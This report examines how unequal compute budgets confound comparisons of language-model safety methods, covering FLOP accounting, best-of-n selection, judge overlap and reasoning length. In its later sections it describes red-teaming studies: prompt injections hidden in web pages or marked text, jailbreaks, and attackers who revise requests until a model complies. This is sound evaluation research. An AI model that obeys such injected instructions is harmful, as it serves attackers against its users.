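# Unequal compute budgets as a confound when comparing AI safety methods

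## How unequal compute can pass for a safety gain

A safety method for a large language model is a change to the model, or to how developers train or run it, that is meant to make harmful answers rarer. For example, developers can fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, have it criticise its own draft before it replies, or draw several replies and return the one that a second model scores as safest. To test a method, researchers usually give the same prompts to the model with and without the method, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides which answers are unsafe. The share of prompts that end in an unsafe answer is the unsafe-response rate. If this rate is lower with the method, the researchers credit the method.

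The two conditions often also differ in compute budget, the amount of computation each may use in training or when answering, and the condition with the method often has the larger budget. More compute improves models by itself. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls as a power law in the compute used in training. Prediction error does not measure safety, and more compute need not make a model safer. When it does, the unsafe-response rate can fall even if the method's own idea contributes nothing. A compute confound is a difference in budget between conditions that could itself explain the difference in their results.

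Some of the clearest cases come from research on reasoning. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several elaborate prompting strategies with self-consistency, a simple baseline that samples several reasoned answers and returns the most common one. The strategies included multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model answer and then respond to each other, and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its earlier attempts and tries again. With up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, self-consistency matched or beat both on all five datasets. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for Reflexion and a related self-revision method at equal token budgets. These results concern accuracy and do not automatically carry over to safety, but they show that published gains can vanish once the baseline has the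 same budget.

### What a comparison between two conditions claims

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary medical trial to separate three kinds of claim. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. The claim that the first number is higher is descriptive and indisputable. The claim that the difference would hold for patients outside the trial is inferential and needs statistics. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and it also depends on whether three-year survival is the right thing to measure, given side effects and cost.

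Chouldechova and colleagues then alter the trial to compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. With enough patients the difference would be statistically significant, but it would not help in judging the treatment, because the two numbers estimate different quantities. They are writing about attack success rates, the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains an unsafe answer, but the point applies directly to unequal budgets, because an unsafe-response rate at one unit of computation and a rate at eight units also estimate different quantities.

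"The method lowered the rate" is also a causal claim. It means that the rate would have been higher without the method, other things being equal. With a confounder, other things are not equal. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary by Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), confounding arises when a supposed cause and its supposed effect share a common cause that the study has not controlled for. For example, hot weather can raise both ice-cream sales and burglaries without either affecting the other.

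A difference in budget is only sometimes a confounder in the textbook sense. If well-funded teams are more likely both to adopt a new method and to train for longer, their funding is a confounder. If the method itself requires eight model calls per answer, the extra computation is part of the method, and in the terms of Igelström and colleagues it is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. This report uses "compute confound" for both situations, because in both the reader sees two rates and cannot tell how much of the gap the idea behind the method produced. The distinction still matters for judging what the researchers were entitled to conclude.

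### Where the computation enters

A method can use a lot of compute before anyone tests the model. Retraining the model adds training steps, and generating the training data may take further compute, which is easy to overlook. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) describes rejection sampling, in which developers generate new candidate answers, filter them with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and fine-tune only on the top ones. Generating the rejected answers uses compute too. Tuning runs add more, because developers repeat the training with different settings and keep the best version.

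The system can use further compute when it answers by generating reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before replying. It can also sample extra answers to the same prompt or make extra model calls, such as to a critic or a safety classifier.

The attacker's effort also belongs on the list, although it lies outside the system under test. Many safety tests include an adversary who tries to extract harmful answers, and an adversary with more attempts will succeed more often. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attacks, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher rate could pick the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the other had a single response. A defence can likewise look strong because the attacker who tested it had few attempts.

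These different uses of compute can all be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP, and training it takes about 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives both figures by counting matrix operations. Running the model, called the forward pass, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with the parameters and how it would change with the inputs to each layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6. The research group EleutherAI gives the same split and attributes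 it to scaling-law papers from OpenAI and DeepMind.

A hypothetical model has 8 billion parameters and gives 500-token answers. Excluding prompt tokens, one answer takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500 = 8 × 10¹² FLOP, and eight sampled answers take eight times that. Suppose the developers fine-tune the model by rejection sampling on 20,000 prompts, generating 16 answers to each and training once on the best. Training on the resulting 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Generating all the answers takes 160 million tokens and about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than five times as much compute as the training. An author who reports only the training steps therefore leaves out most of the compute, even before counting the reward model's scoring.

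Both formulas are approximations that leave out the compute used by attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. This compute grows with the square of the text's length. According to the same textbook chapter, attention accounts for the larger part of training compute once the text is longer than eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so it makes sense to count only the parameters active for a token. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the training formula with a fuller, component-by-component count.

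It is harder to decide which computation to include. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives one set of rules for deciding which models exceed the legal thresholds of the EU's AI Act. For some large models, the Commission accepts the same factor of 6, so 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens come to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public training data and keeps 10, all 100 count. Developers need not count exploratory research that contributes only through lessons learnt by humans, or the training of auxiliary reward models. These exclusions may be reasonable for a threshold on the size of a finished model, but they would be a mistake in a comparison of safety methods. The total could omit pilot runs that only taught the researchers which settings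 to use, and one condition may have had many more of those runs than the other.

### A two-by-two example

In this example with invented numbers, researchers measure the unsafe-response rate of a baseline and a new method, each at an ordinary compute budget (1x) and at eight times that budget (8x).

| | Budget 1x | Budget 8x |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 9% |
| With the method | 18% | 7% |

An author who runs the baseline at 1x and the method at 8x compares 20% with 7% and reports a fall of 13 percentage points. The other two cells show that most of this fall comes from the extra compute. Giving the baseline eight times the compute, without the new method, lowers the rate from 20% to 9%, a fall of 11 points. Adding the method at that budget lowers it from 9% to 7%, a further 2 points. The order makes no difference here, since adding the method first also lowers the rate by 2 points and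 raising the budget afterwards lowers it by 11.

A significance test on the headline result would not expose the problem. With 1,000 independent prompts in each cell, the 13-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 2-point gain from the method itself has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the experiment has not clearly established that the method has any effect.

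If the last cell were 3% instead of 7% and the others stayed the same, the author would report a 17-point gain, and the split between method and budget would now depend on which changed first. If the budget rises first, it accounts for 11 points and the method for 6. If the method comes first, it accounts for 2 points and the budget for 15. The order matters because the method and the budget interact: their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The method alone adds 2 points at 1x, the extra budget alone adds 11 for the baseline, and the remaining 4 appear only when both are present. The method uses extra computation better than the baseline does, which could be a real achievement.

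The author who ran only two cells cannot know any of this. All four of the following grids contain the same published comparison, 20% against 3%:

| Baseline, 1x | Baseline, 8x | Method, 1x | Method, 8x | Source of the 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 20% | 3% | The budget alone |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | 3% | The method alone |
| 20% | 9% | 14% | 3% | Budget 11, method 6 |
| 20% | 9% | 18% | 3% | Budget 11, method 2, interaction 4 |

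Running the baseline at 8x would show how much the method adds at that budget. The researchers would still need all four cells to distinguish the last two grids, which differ only in how the method performs at 1x.

They should also report the four rates themselves, because whether an interaction exists depends partly on the scale, as Igelström and colleagues point out for effects in general. In the original grid, the method lowers the rate of unsafe answers by 2 percentage points at both budgets (20% to 18% at 1x, 9% to 7% at 8x), so there is no interaction in percentage points. There is one in proportional terms, because the method removes a tenth of the unsafe answers at 1x and more than a fifth at 8x.

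Such interactions occur in practice. Wang and colleagues found that Tree-of-Thoughts, which searches through branching partial solutions, beat simpler strategies by a wide margin on a number puzzle with GPT-4, because the others stopped improving early while the search benefited from a large budget. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it lost to self-consistency. In multi-agent debate with six agents, the first six calls are the same as self-consistency. In the second round, when the agents start to read each other's answers, further calls improved results noticeably less than plain sampling did.

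### Claims about an idea and claims about a package

Papers on safety methods tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the mechanism the researchers proposed, such as a form of self-criticism, makes the model safer. The second is that the model becomes safer through the combined effect of everything that changed between the conditions, including the extra computation.

In the original example, the package claim is true. A company that moves from the baseline at 1x compute to the method at 8x will see its unsafe-response rate fall from 20% to 7%, and it may not care why. But it might care that it could have cut the rate to 9% by spending the same money on the baseline. The claim about the idea depends on comparing 9% with 7%, and the author never made that comparison.

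In the terms used by Igelström and colleagues, the package claim concerns the total effect, and the claim about the idea concerns a controlled direct effect. A controlled direct effect is the effect of a cause while a mediator (here the budget) stays fixed at a chosen level. When cause and mediator interact, this effect differs at each level. In the version with 3% in the last cell, the idea helps by 2 points at 1x and 6 points at 8x, so a claim about the idea is incomplete without a budget. Subtracting either figure from the total of 17 does not give the effect of compute, because the remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation when there is an interaction.

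Wang and colleagues propose that a strategy should count as effective only if it beats a baseline with the same compute budget. This is the right test for an idea, and it can be applied even to methods that are only a way of spending compute. Sampling eight answers and keeping the safest, for example, can't be done with the compute for one answer. This gives some force to the objection that the test doesn't suit such methods, but a simpler procedure can be given the same eightfold budget. Anyone who claims that the method's way of spending that budget is effective has to show that it beats the simpler procedure.

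Published results often show only the combined effect of a method and the compute spent on it. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, includes a summary table in which the average harmful rate falls from 16.22% for the base model to 3.63% for the best variant. The table has columns for harmful answers, jailbreaks, general ability and over-refusal, but not for compute. Two rival methods in the table, which score 10.26% and 10.72%, are better comparators than the base model, but the table does not show whether their compute budgets were similar to the best variant's.

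*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, addresses the problem openly. It compares five models whose pre-training budgets differ by orders of magnitude, and it attributes the gap in general ability to that difference. It argues that the safety comparison is still valid because it concerns how the finished models behave on identical prompts. This is correct as a description of those five models. It would not be enough to credit the safety training of one of them, because heavier pre-training could also affect how a model responds to safety training, and identical prompts do not rule that out.

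### How budgets drift apart

Compute budgets can become unequal without bad faith, through decisions that are each easy to defend. A team may start with equal budgets, then extend its method's pilot run because the results were still improving when it ended. Nobody extends the baseline's run, because nobody on the team is responsible for the baseline. The method needs its output in a fixed format, so a script retries when the format is wrong, which gives the method extra attempts that the baseline doesn't get. Someone then adds another model call to handle a common failure. The baseline's score may come from an older paper by researchers who had less compute and no reason to tune for this test.

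It is hard to tell from a finished paper, even a careful one, how much tuning each method received. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) discloses more than many papers do, including training hours and costs, but the caption of its compute table limits the figures to "the final-paper runs", which would exclude pilot runs. On one of its safety tasks, ordinary supervised fine-tuning used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for all three base models, whereas the new method used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for one and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the other two. These final settings could mean that the new method needs different settings for different models, that it had more tuning runs, or both.

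Budgets can also match in one unit and differ in another. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), which is about planning rather than safety, gave every method the same number of simulator steps. It acknowledges that its tree search makes more model calls per step than a policy that answers once, and it reports calls, tokens and delays alongside the scores. A shared cap can also hide unequal use. If both conditions may use ten calls per prompt, but the baseline stops after one and the method uses all ten, the method has used ten times as many calls.

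*Sample More, Reflect Less* observes that, outside of audits, equal-compute comparisons appear mostly in papers that propose a new method, to show that it wins. The people who choose the baseline's budget therefore usually hope to beat that baseline. Readers can seldom correct an unequal comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that doing so is often infeasible unless the researchers logged their experiments in fine detail, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

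## Drawing several answers and keeping the safest

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use extra computation to lower the unsafe-response rate. The system samples n answers to one prompt from the same model. A selector, which can be a reward model, a safety classifier or a fixed rule, scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because the user sees only one answer, readers of a results table may not notice that best-of-16 generated sixteen times as much text as the single sample it is compared with.

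Drawing n answers helps only if they differ. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and developers set the degree of randomness with a parameter called temperature. At temperature zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so sixteen answers are no better than one. The selector also uses compute. If compute is estimated as 2 × parameters × tokens, a selector as large as the model uses about as much to read an answer as the model used to write it. Best-of-4 with such a selector therefore uses about eight times as much compute as a single answer, with about half going to selection.

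### The ideal case

Suppose that each sample is unsafe with probability p, that the samples are independent, and that the selector always finds a safe answer if there is one. The system then returns an unsafe answer only when all n samples are unsafe, which happens with probability pⁿ. If p is 10%, the system's rate of unsafe answers falls to 1% with two samples and 0.01% with four.

Suppose a team has a method that lowers p from 10% to 9%, and its pipeline also includes best-of-4. The method scores 0.09⁴, or 0.0066%, while the baseline, with one sample per prompt, scores 10%. The team could report that unsafe answers have become about 1,500 times rarer. But the baseline with best-of-4 scores 0.01%, so sampling alone makes unsafe answers 1,000 times rarer, and the method contributes a further factor of about 1.5.

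The method removes a tenth of the unsafe answers at n = 1 and about a third at n = 4, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. This larger gain is real, but hardly any experiment could detect it. On 1,000 prompts, both best-of-4 conditions would most likely produce no unsafe answers. Distinguishing unsafe-answer rates of 0.0066% and 0.01% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 1.1 million prompts per condition, compared with about 13,500 to distinguish 9% from 10% at n = 1.

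### Selectors that make mistakes

Real selectors let some unsafe answers through. Suppose a selector passes 95% of safe answers and 20% of unsafe ones, and the system returns a random answer from those that pass. If 10% of answers are unsafe (p = 10%), then 2% of all answers are unsafe and pass (0.10 × 0.20), while 85.5% are safe and pass (0.90 × 0.95). About 2.3% of the passing answers are therefore unsafe (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855)).

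This result does not depend on the number of samples. Drawing more makes it more likely that at least one answer passes, but does not make a passing answer more likely to be safe. By n = 4, at least one answer passes for more than 99.9% of prompts, so further samples have almost no effect. The method with p = 9% has a floor of about 2.0% under the same selector. Compared with a single-sample baseline at 10%, it appears to gain 8 points, but only about a quarter of a point comes from the method itself.

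Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this ceiling in programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their selectors were unit tests, which are short checks of whether a program gives the right output. They sampled programs from several models, kept those that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and then ran much larger test sets on the programs they had kept. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set counted as a false positive, which corresponds to an unsafe answer that a safety selector accepts.

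Weaker models produced false positives at higher rates on the same tests, so a selector's error rate depends partly on the model whose answers it screens. For some of these models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt, so no amount of resampling could have closed the gap. In a safety experiment, the 20% in the example above could be 10% for the baseline and 30% for the method, perhaps because safety training removed the crude failures and left the subtle ones. The selector would then not be equally effective in both conditions, even if both used the same selector and the same n.

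Stroebl and colleagues separate verification, in which the selector accepts or rejects each answer, from ranking, in which it picks the answer with the highest score. A ranking selector has no fixed minimum score for acceptance, and as n grows it returns answers with higher and higher scores. If unsafe answers are common among those with the very highest scores, the unsafe-response rate will eventually rise with n.

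### Prompts that fail every time

The formula pⁿ also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to draw an unsafe answer. Suppose instead that 8% of prompts always draw one and the other 92% draw one about 2.2% of the time. The average is still 10%, so one sample per prompt could not reveal the difference. With best-of-4 and a perfect selector, the 92% almost never fail, but the 8% still fail every time because the selector has no safe answer to choose. The overall failure rate is about 8%, which is 800 times the 0.01% that pⁿ predicts.

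Milder differences between prompts have a smaller effect in the same direction. If half the prompts fail 20% of the time and half never fail, best-of-4 fails 0.08% of the time, not the 0.01% that the formula gives for the average rate of 10%. By Jensen's inequality, the average of pⁿ over prompts is never lower than the nth power of the average p, so applying the formula to an average rate overstates how much sampling reduces failures unless all the prompts have the same failure rate.

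Single-sample scores can also hide a real difference between methods. Suppose a second model always fails on 4% of prompts and fails 6.25% of the time on the other 96%. Its single-sample failure rate is again 10%, but with best-of-4 it falls to about 4%, half the rate of the model that always fails on 8% of prompts. A method that gets a model to occasionally succeed on prompts it used to always fail helps anyone who plans to resample, but a comparison at n = 1 might show no benefit.

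Extra sampling can be harmful when the selector makes errors and some prompts are stubborn. Suppose the system uses the selector that passes 20% of unsafe answers, and refuses when nothing passes. On a stubborn prompt every sample is unsafe, so each extra sample is another chance for an unsafe answer to pass. An unsafe answer gets through 20% of the time with one sample and 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time with four. The table shows the overall unsafe-response rate for each combination of assumptions, starting from a model whose average rate is 10% before selection.

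| Assumptions | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector, equally hard prompts | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Imperfect selector, equally hard prompts, random answer if none passes | 10% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Perfect selector, 8% of prompts always fail | 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Imperfect selector, 8% always fail, refusal if none passes | 2.0% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

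In the last row, the system with one sample is a model with a safety filter. It refuses 12.5% of prompts, many of them harmful. Sampling four times cuts refusals to about 3%, but many of the answers that replace them are unsafe. The calculation assumes that the selector errs independently on each sample. Its errors on similar answers to the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make the rise with n less steep.

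Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern in code. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. This happened because most tasks were either easy or hard. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so the tasks that needed more attempts were the hard ones, on which false positives were more likely. The researchers then gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 4. The optimal number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was not to try at all. The false-positive rate rose much more gradually for some model families, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason, so the five-attempt limit should not be assumed to apply to safety work.

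### How far selection can move the output

Researchers often describe the effect of best-of-n with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Papers treated this value as exact until *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami et al., 2024) showed that it is an upper bound.

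The formula follows from ranking the answers. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, so choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by this factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor under the new distribution, which is log n + (n − 1) × E[log u]. For the best of n, E[log u] is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that scores are continuous with no ties. A real model has a discrete set of possible answers, so the true divergence can be smaller.

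The bound is 0.64 at n = 4, 1.20 at n = 8 and 2.05 at n = 20, so it grows much more slowly than the compute used. But a small divergence can still accompany a large change in safety. Removing every unsafe answer from a model with p = 10% produces a divergence of −log 0.9, or 0.11, which is well below the bound for two samples.

The bound also holds whether the selector is good or bad. Because the ratio never exceeds n, selection can make any kind of answer, safe or unsafe, at most n times as common. A selector that always preferred unsafe answers would raise their rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 57% for p = 10% and n = 8. If a paper reports n and the KL bound, readers can tell how much selection could have changed the output, but they still need a separate test to know whether it improved safety.

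### When the selector resembles the judge

Best-of-n can look even better if the same model both selects the answers and judges them in the evaluation. As a judge, the imperfect selector from the earlier example flags exactly the answers it would fail in selection. With equally hard prompts and p = 10%, it flags 12.5% of single samples, because it catches 80% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. With best-of-4, it flags an answer only if all four samples failed, so the measured rate is 0.125⁴, or about 0.02%. The true rate of unsafe answers is 2.3%, nearly a hundred times as high.

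A different judge that erred equally often, but independently of the selector, would flag 6.7% of the same answers as unsafe. Most of these would be false alarms, but the judge's errors would not favour the answers the selector passed. A judge that shares the selector's errors misses exactly the unsafe answers that the selector let through. Two different models trained on similar data with similar labels would have partly correlated errors, so their results would fall between these two cases.

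Stroebl and colleagues note that their findings "would have been invisible" had they used the original unit tests for both selection and scoring. They could see the false positives only because someone had written a larger set of tests. Safety researchers seldom have an equivalent, because there is no exhaustive test of whether an answer is harmful, and it is tempting to use the best available classifier both to select answers and to score them.

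Matching the budgets doesn't solve this problem. If the baseline also gets best-of-4 with the judge as its selector, both conditions will score close to zero, and the comparison will provide little information about either.

### Rejection sampling at Anthropic in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early large comparison of this kind. In this Anthropic study, 324 crowdworkers tried to get harmful answers from four types of model, each in three sizes up to 52 billion parameters. The types were a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt; the same model prompted with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour; a rejection-sampling model; and a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

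At each turn the worker saw two answers and chose the more harmful one. For most model types the system generated only two. The rejection-sampling model generated sixteen, ranked them with a preference model trained to recognise harm, and showed the two least harmful. In a footnote, Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection-sampling model of N parameters actually has 2N, because the preference model is as large as the model whose answers it ranks. Sixteen generations and sixteen scorings take about sixteen times the compute of two plain generations, not counting the compute both models need to read the earlier conversation.

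Rejection sampling was the hardest type to attack at any size. Its sixteen answers came from the fourteen-example model, so that model serves as a control for random selection, because picking two of the sixteen answers at random is statistically the same as generating two new ones. The difference between the two conditions therefore measures the combined effect of the extra sampling and the preference model. The workers' own success ratings showed no discernible difference between the one-example and fourteen-example models, which had equal sampling budgets.

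The comparison with RLHF is harder to interpret. At 52 billion parameters, RLHF and rejection sampling had similar harmlessness scores but used computation at different stages. Ganguli and colleagues point out that RLHF needs more computation to train and less to run, while rejection sampling is the reverse. None of the four model types combined RLHF with sixteen samples. The team also tried no number other than sixteen, so the results don't show whether four samples would have done nearly as well.

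The harmlessness scores came from the same preference model that had selected the answers and supplied the training signal for RLHF. Using one model to both select and score answers cannot fully explain why rejection sampling did best, because workers who did not know which model they were attacking also found it the hardest to defeat. Their ratings were noisy, though, with low agreement between raters in a follow-up on two of the other model types. The team's impression was that the rejection-sampling model tended to be harmless by being evasive. Choosing the two least harmful answers out of sixteen is likely to produce this evasiveness, which would not show in a safety score alone.

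### Eight samples and a new selector

Single-sample baselines remain common, although recent papers sometimes add controls that draw the same number of answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied models trained by deliberative alignment, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model's written reasoning about safety policies. Across combinations of seven teachers and six students, they found that students often gave an unsafe answer to a prompt that they would answer safely on another try. They attributed the unsafe answers to habits the students had kept from their original versions.

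Their selector uses this idea by comparing the internal state of the trained student with that of its original version at the end of each answer, then returning the answer for which the two are least similar. With n = 8 answers, the average attack success rate fell by 28% on DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT, three sets of adversarial prompts. These are relative reductions against a baseline that answered once. The selector also has to run the original model over all eight answers, so it uses roughly sixteen times as much compute as the baseline.

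Pathmanathan and Huang tested a random pick from the eight answers, and it changed the average rate by less than 3% on all three benchmarks. This is expected, since a random pick has the same distribution as a single sample. It also rules out that generating eight answers helps regardless of how the system chooses among them. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, random selection showed a 25% rise on one benchmark, which is oddly large and may reflect noise or a misprint.

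Another selector, which compared the token probabilities of the trained student and its original version instead of their internal states, lowered the average attack success rate by between 17% and 32% at n = 8. Perplexity and self-certainty, two measures of how confident a model is in its own text, did worse than random selection, although they had worked well in mathematics. Self-certainty raised the average rate by 46% on DAN and 87% on StrongREJECT. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, the rate on DAN was 25.3% with a single answer, 14.4% with the selector based on internal states and 69.6% with self-certainty. Under the ideal formula, eight samples would have cut that rate to about 0.002%. The same budget therefore made the model much safer or much less safe depending on the selector, and even the better selectors fell far short of the ideal.

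The main comparisons don't include a plain safety classifier. Random selection and confidence scores are reasonable baselines for testing the claim that a model's internal state carries useful information about safety, particularly as the selector's advertised advantage is that it needs no external reward model. But someone with enough compute to generate eight answers can probably also run a small classifier, and may want to know which selector works better. The test would need a second classifier, because Llama-3-Guard-8B, which filtered the training data and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, was also the judge. Using it as the selector would produce the overlap described above. The researchers' own selector does not have this problem, because it doesn't use the judge to choose an answer.

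The selected answers were also less useful, with average accuracy falling by about 8% on a set of mathematics problems and 11% on a set of general-knowledge questions. Against an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt, best-of-8 lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 66% on one model and left it at 18% on another. Pathmanathan and Huang reasonably present this as evidence that selection does not weaken the models' resistance, but most of the benefit disappeared in the two cases they tried.

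### Twenty samples and a safety weight

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, study how much weight a selector should give to safety. Their selector scores each answer as r − λc, where r is a reward model's score for helpfulness, c is a second model's score for harm, and λ is the amount of helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harm. Their procedure for choosing λ, called Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), looks for the smallest λ that keeps the average harm score within a chosen limit, using 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 answers each.

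The experiments used best-of-20 on two models with about 3 billion parameters. Two of the comparison conditions also had 20 samples: one set λ to zero, so that selection depended only on helpfulness, and the other set λ well above the calibrated value. These are good controls for the choice of λ because only λ differs. When scored by the published "beaver" reward and cost models, the Llama answers were highly harmful at λ = 0, while the excessive λ reduced helpfulness for a marginal gain in safety. The experiments did not include a condition that picked one of the 20 answers at random.

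The fine-tuned models in the comparison were an ordinary instruction-tuned model and two models trained on safety preferences, one with Safe RLHF and one with SafeDPO. Chittepu and colleagues do not report best-of-20 for any of them. They conclude that calibrated best-of-20 comes close to the fine-tuned methods without changing the model's weights. Under the beaver judges, it was more helpful than SafeDPO and comparably safe. This is informative as a comparison of complete systems, but it cannot show that calibrated selection is as good a technique as safety fine-tuning, because SafeDPO with 20 samples and the same selector might have done considerably better. The selection method also requires trained reward and cost models, and the calibration alone requires 40,000 generated answers.

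Raising the safety weight λ also had diminishing returns. On the Llama model with 20 samples, the average cost (lower is safer) was −3.5 with λ at zero, −4.1 with λ at about 0.6, and −4.5 with λ at about 17. A target of −5 was infeasible. Once selection depends almost entirely on safety, reducing the cost further requires better candidates or more of them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. The beaver judges come from the group that developed Safe RLHF, whose training protocol and code Chittepu and colleagues also followed for their selector. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, helpfulness and harmlessness were about the same with λ at zero, at its calibrated value and above it. By this measure, the selector's safety term added very little to what 20 samples and a helpfulness score had already achieved.

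A close relationship between selector and judge would produce this pattern, but Chittepu and colleagues offer another explanation. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the beaver models, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini was merging the two into one impression of quality. Its ratings would then not reveal a selector trading one for the other. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the beaver models to assess the trade-off. Their explanation is plausible, but both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Human raters, or a judge that scores the two qualities separately and was trained on unrelated data, could show how much of the effect of λ remains.

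## Longer reasoning before the answer

Best-of-n uses extra compute to generate several separate answers, while a reasoning model can use it on a single answer by writing more reasoning tokens (its chain of thought) before the reply. The model generates the reasoning and the reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 32 billion parameters uses about 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP for 100 tokens of reasoning and about 10¹⁵ for 16,000.

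Many recent safety methods make the model reason about safety before it answers. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) prompts the model to assess the safety of a request inside one pair of tags and to answer inside another. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for keeping to this format, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones well. The reward doesn't constrain the reasoning itself, so its length can drift during training.

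A model trained to reason about safety before answering generates more tokens than a baseline that answers directly. If the trained model refuses harmful requests more often, the cause could be the content of its reasoning or the extra tokens. The training could also have changed the model so that it would refuse even without reasoning.

Total token counts can hide a difference in reasoning length. Suppose the baseline complies with a harmful request in 400 tokens without reasoning first, while the method writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then a 20-token refusal. The method uses fewer tokens overall, but its reasoning can affect whether it complies. For this comparison, the number of tokens before the answer matters more than the total.

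### More reasoning and nothing else

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, examined how much extra reasoning alone protects a model from attacks. The researchers tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort. They did no adversarial training (training on attacks) for these tasks and, except in the image tests, added no special defensive prompts. They measured how attack success varied with the amount of reasoning and with the attacker's resources, which were the length of the inserted text, the number of attempts or the number of optimisation steps, depending on the attack.

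Most of the tasks were unambiguous. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked stretch of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Filling the marked stretch with more misleading examples raised the attacker's success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. When the attacker hid instructions in a web page, more reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings. Attackers who could optimise the model's numerical inputs directly were harder to stop, though more reasoning still helped on nearly all tasks.

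The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct number, the attack's success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little reasoning the model could not fully carry out the attacker's instruction. Reasoning could therefore appear to make a model less safe if a study compared only very short and moderate reasoning, and safer if it compared only moderate and long reasoning.

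The results were different for misuse prompts, which ask for help with harmful acts. An automated attacker that could revise its request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information with legitimate uses, and the grader counted a helpful reply as a success even though it might no longer violate the model's policy. This explanation is plausible, but it means the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps against clear violations. In another test, which applied 35 known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) to 60 harmful requests, robustness rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

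Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried the prompts from each level on the other four.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
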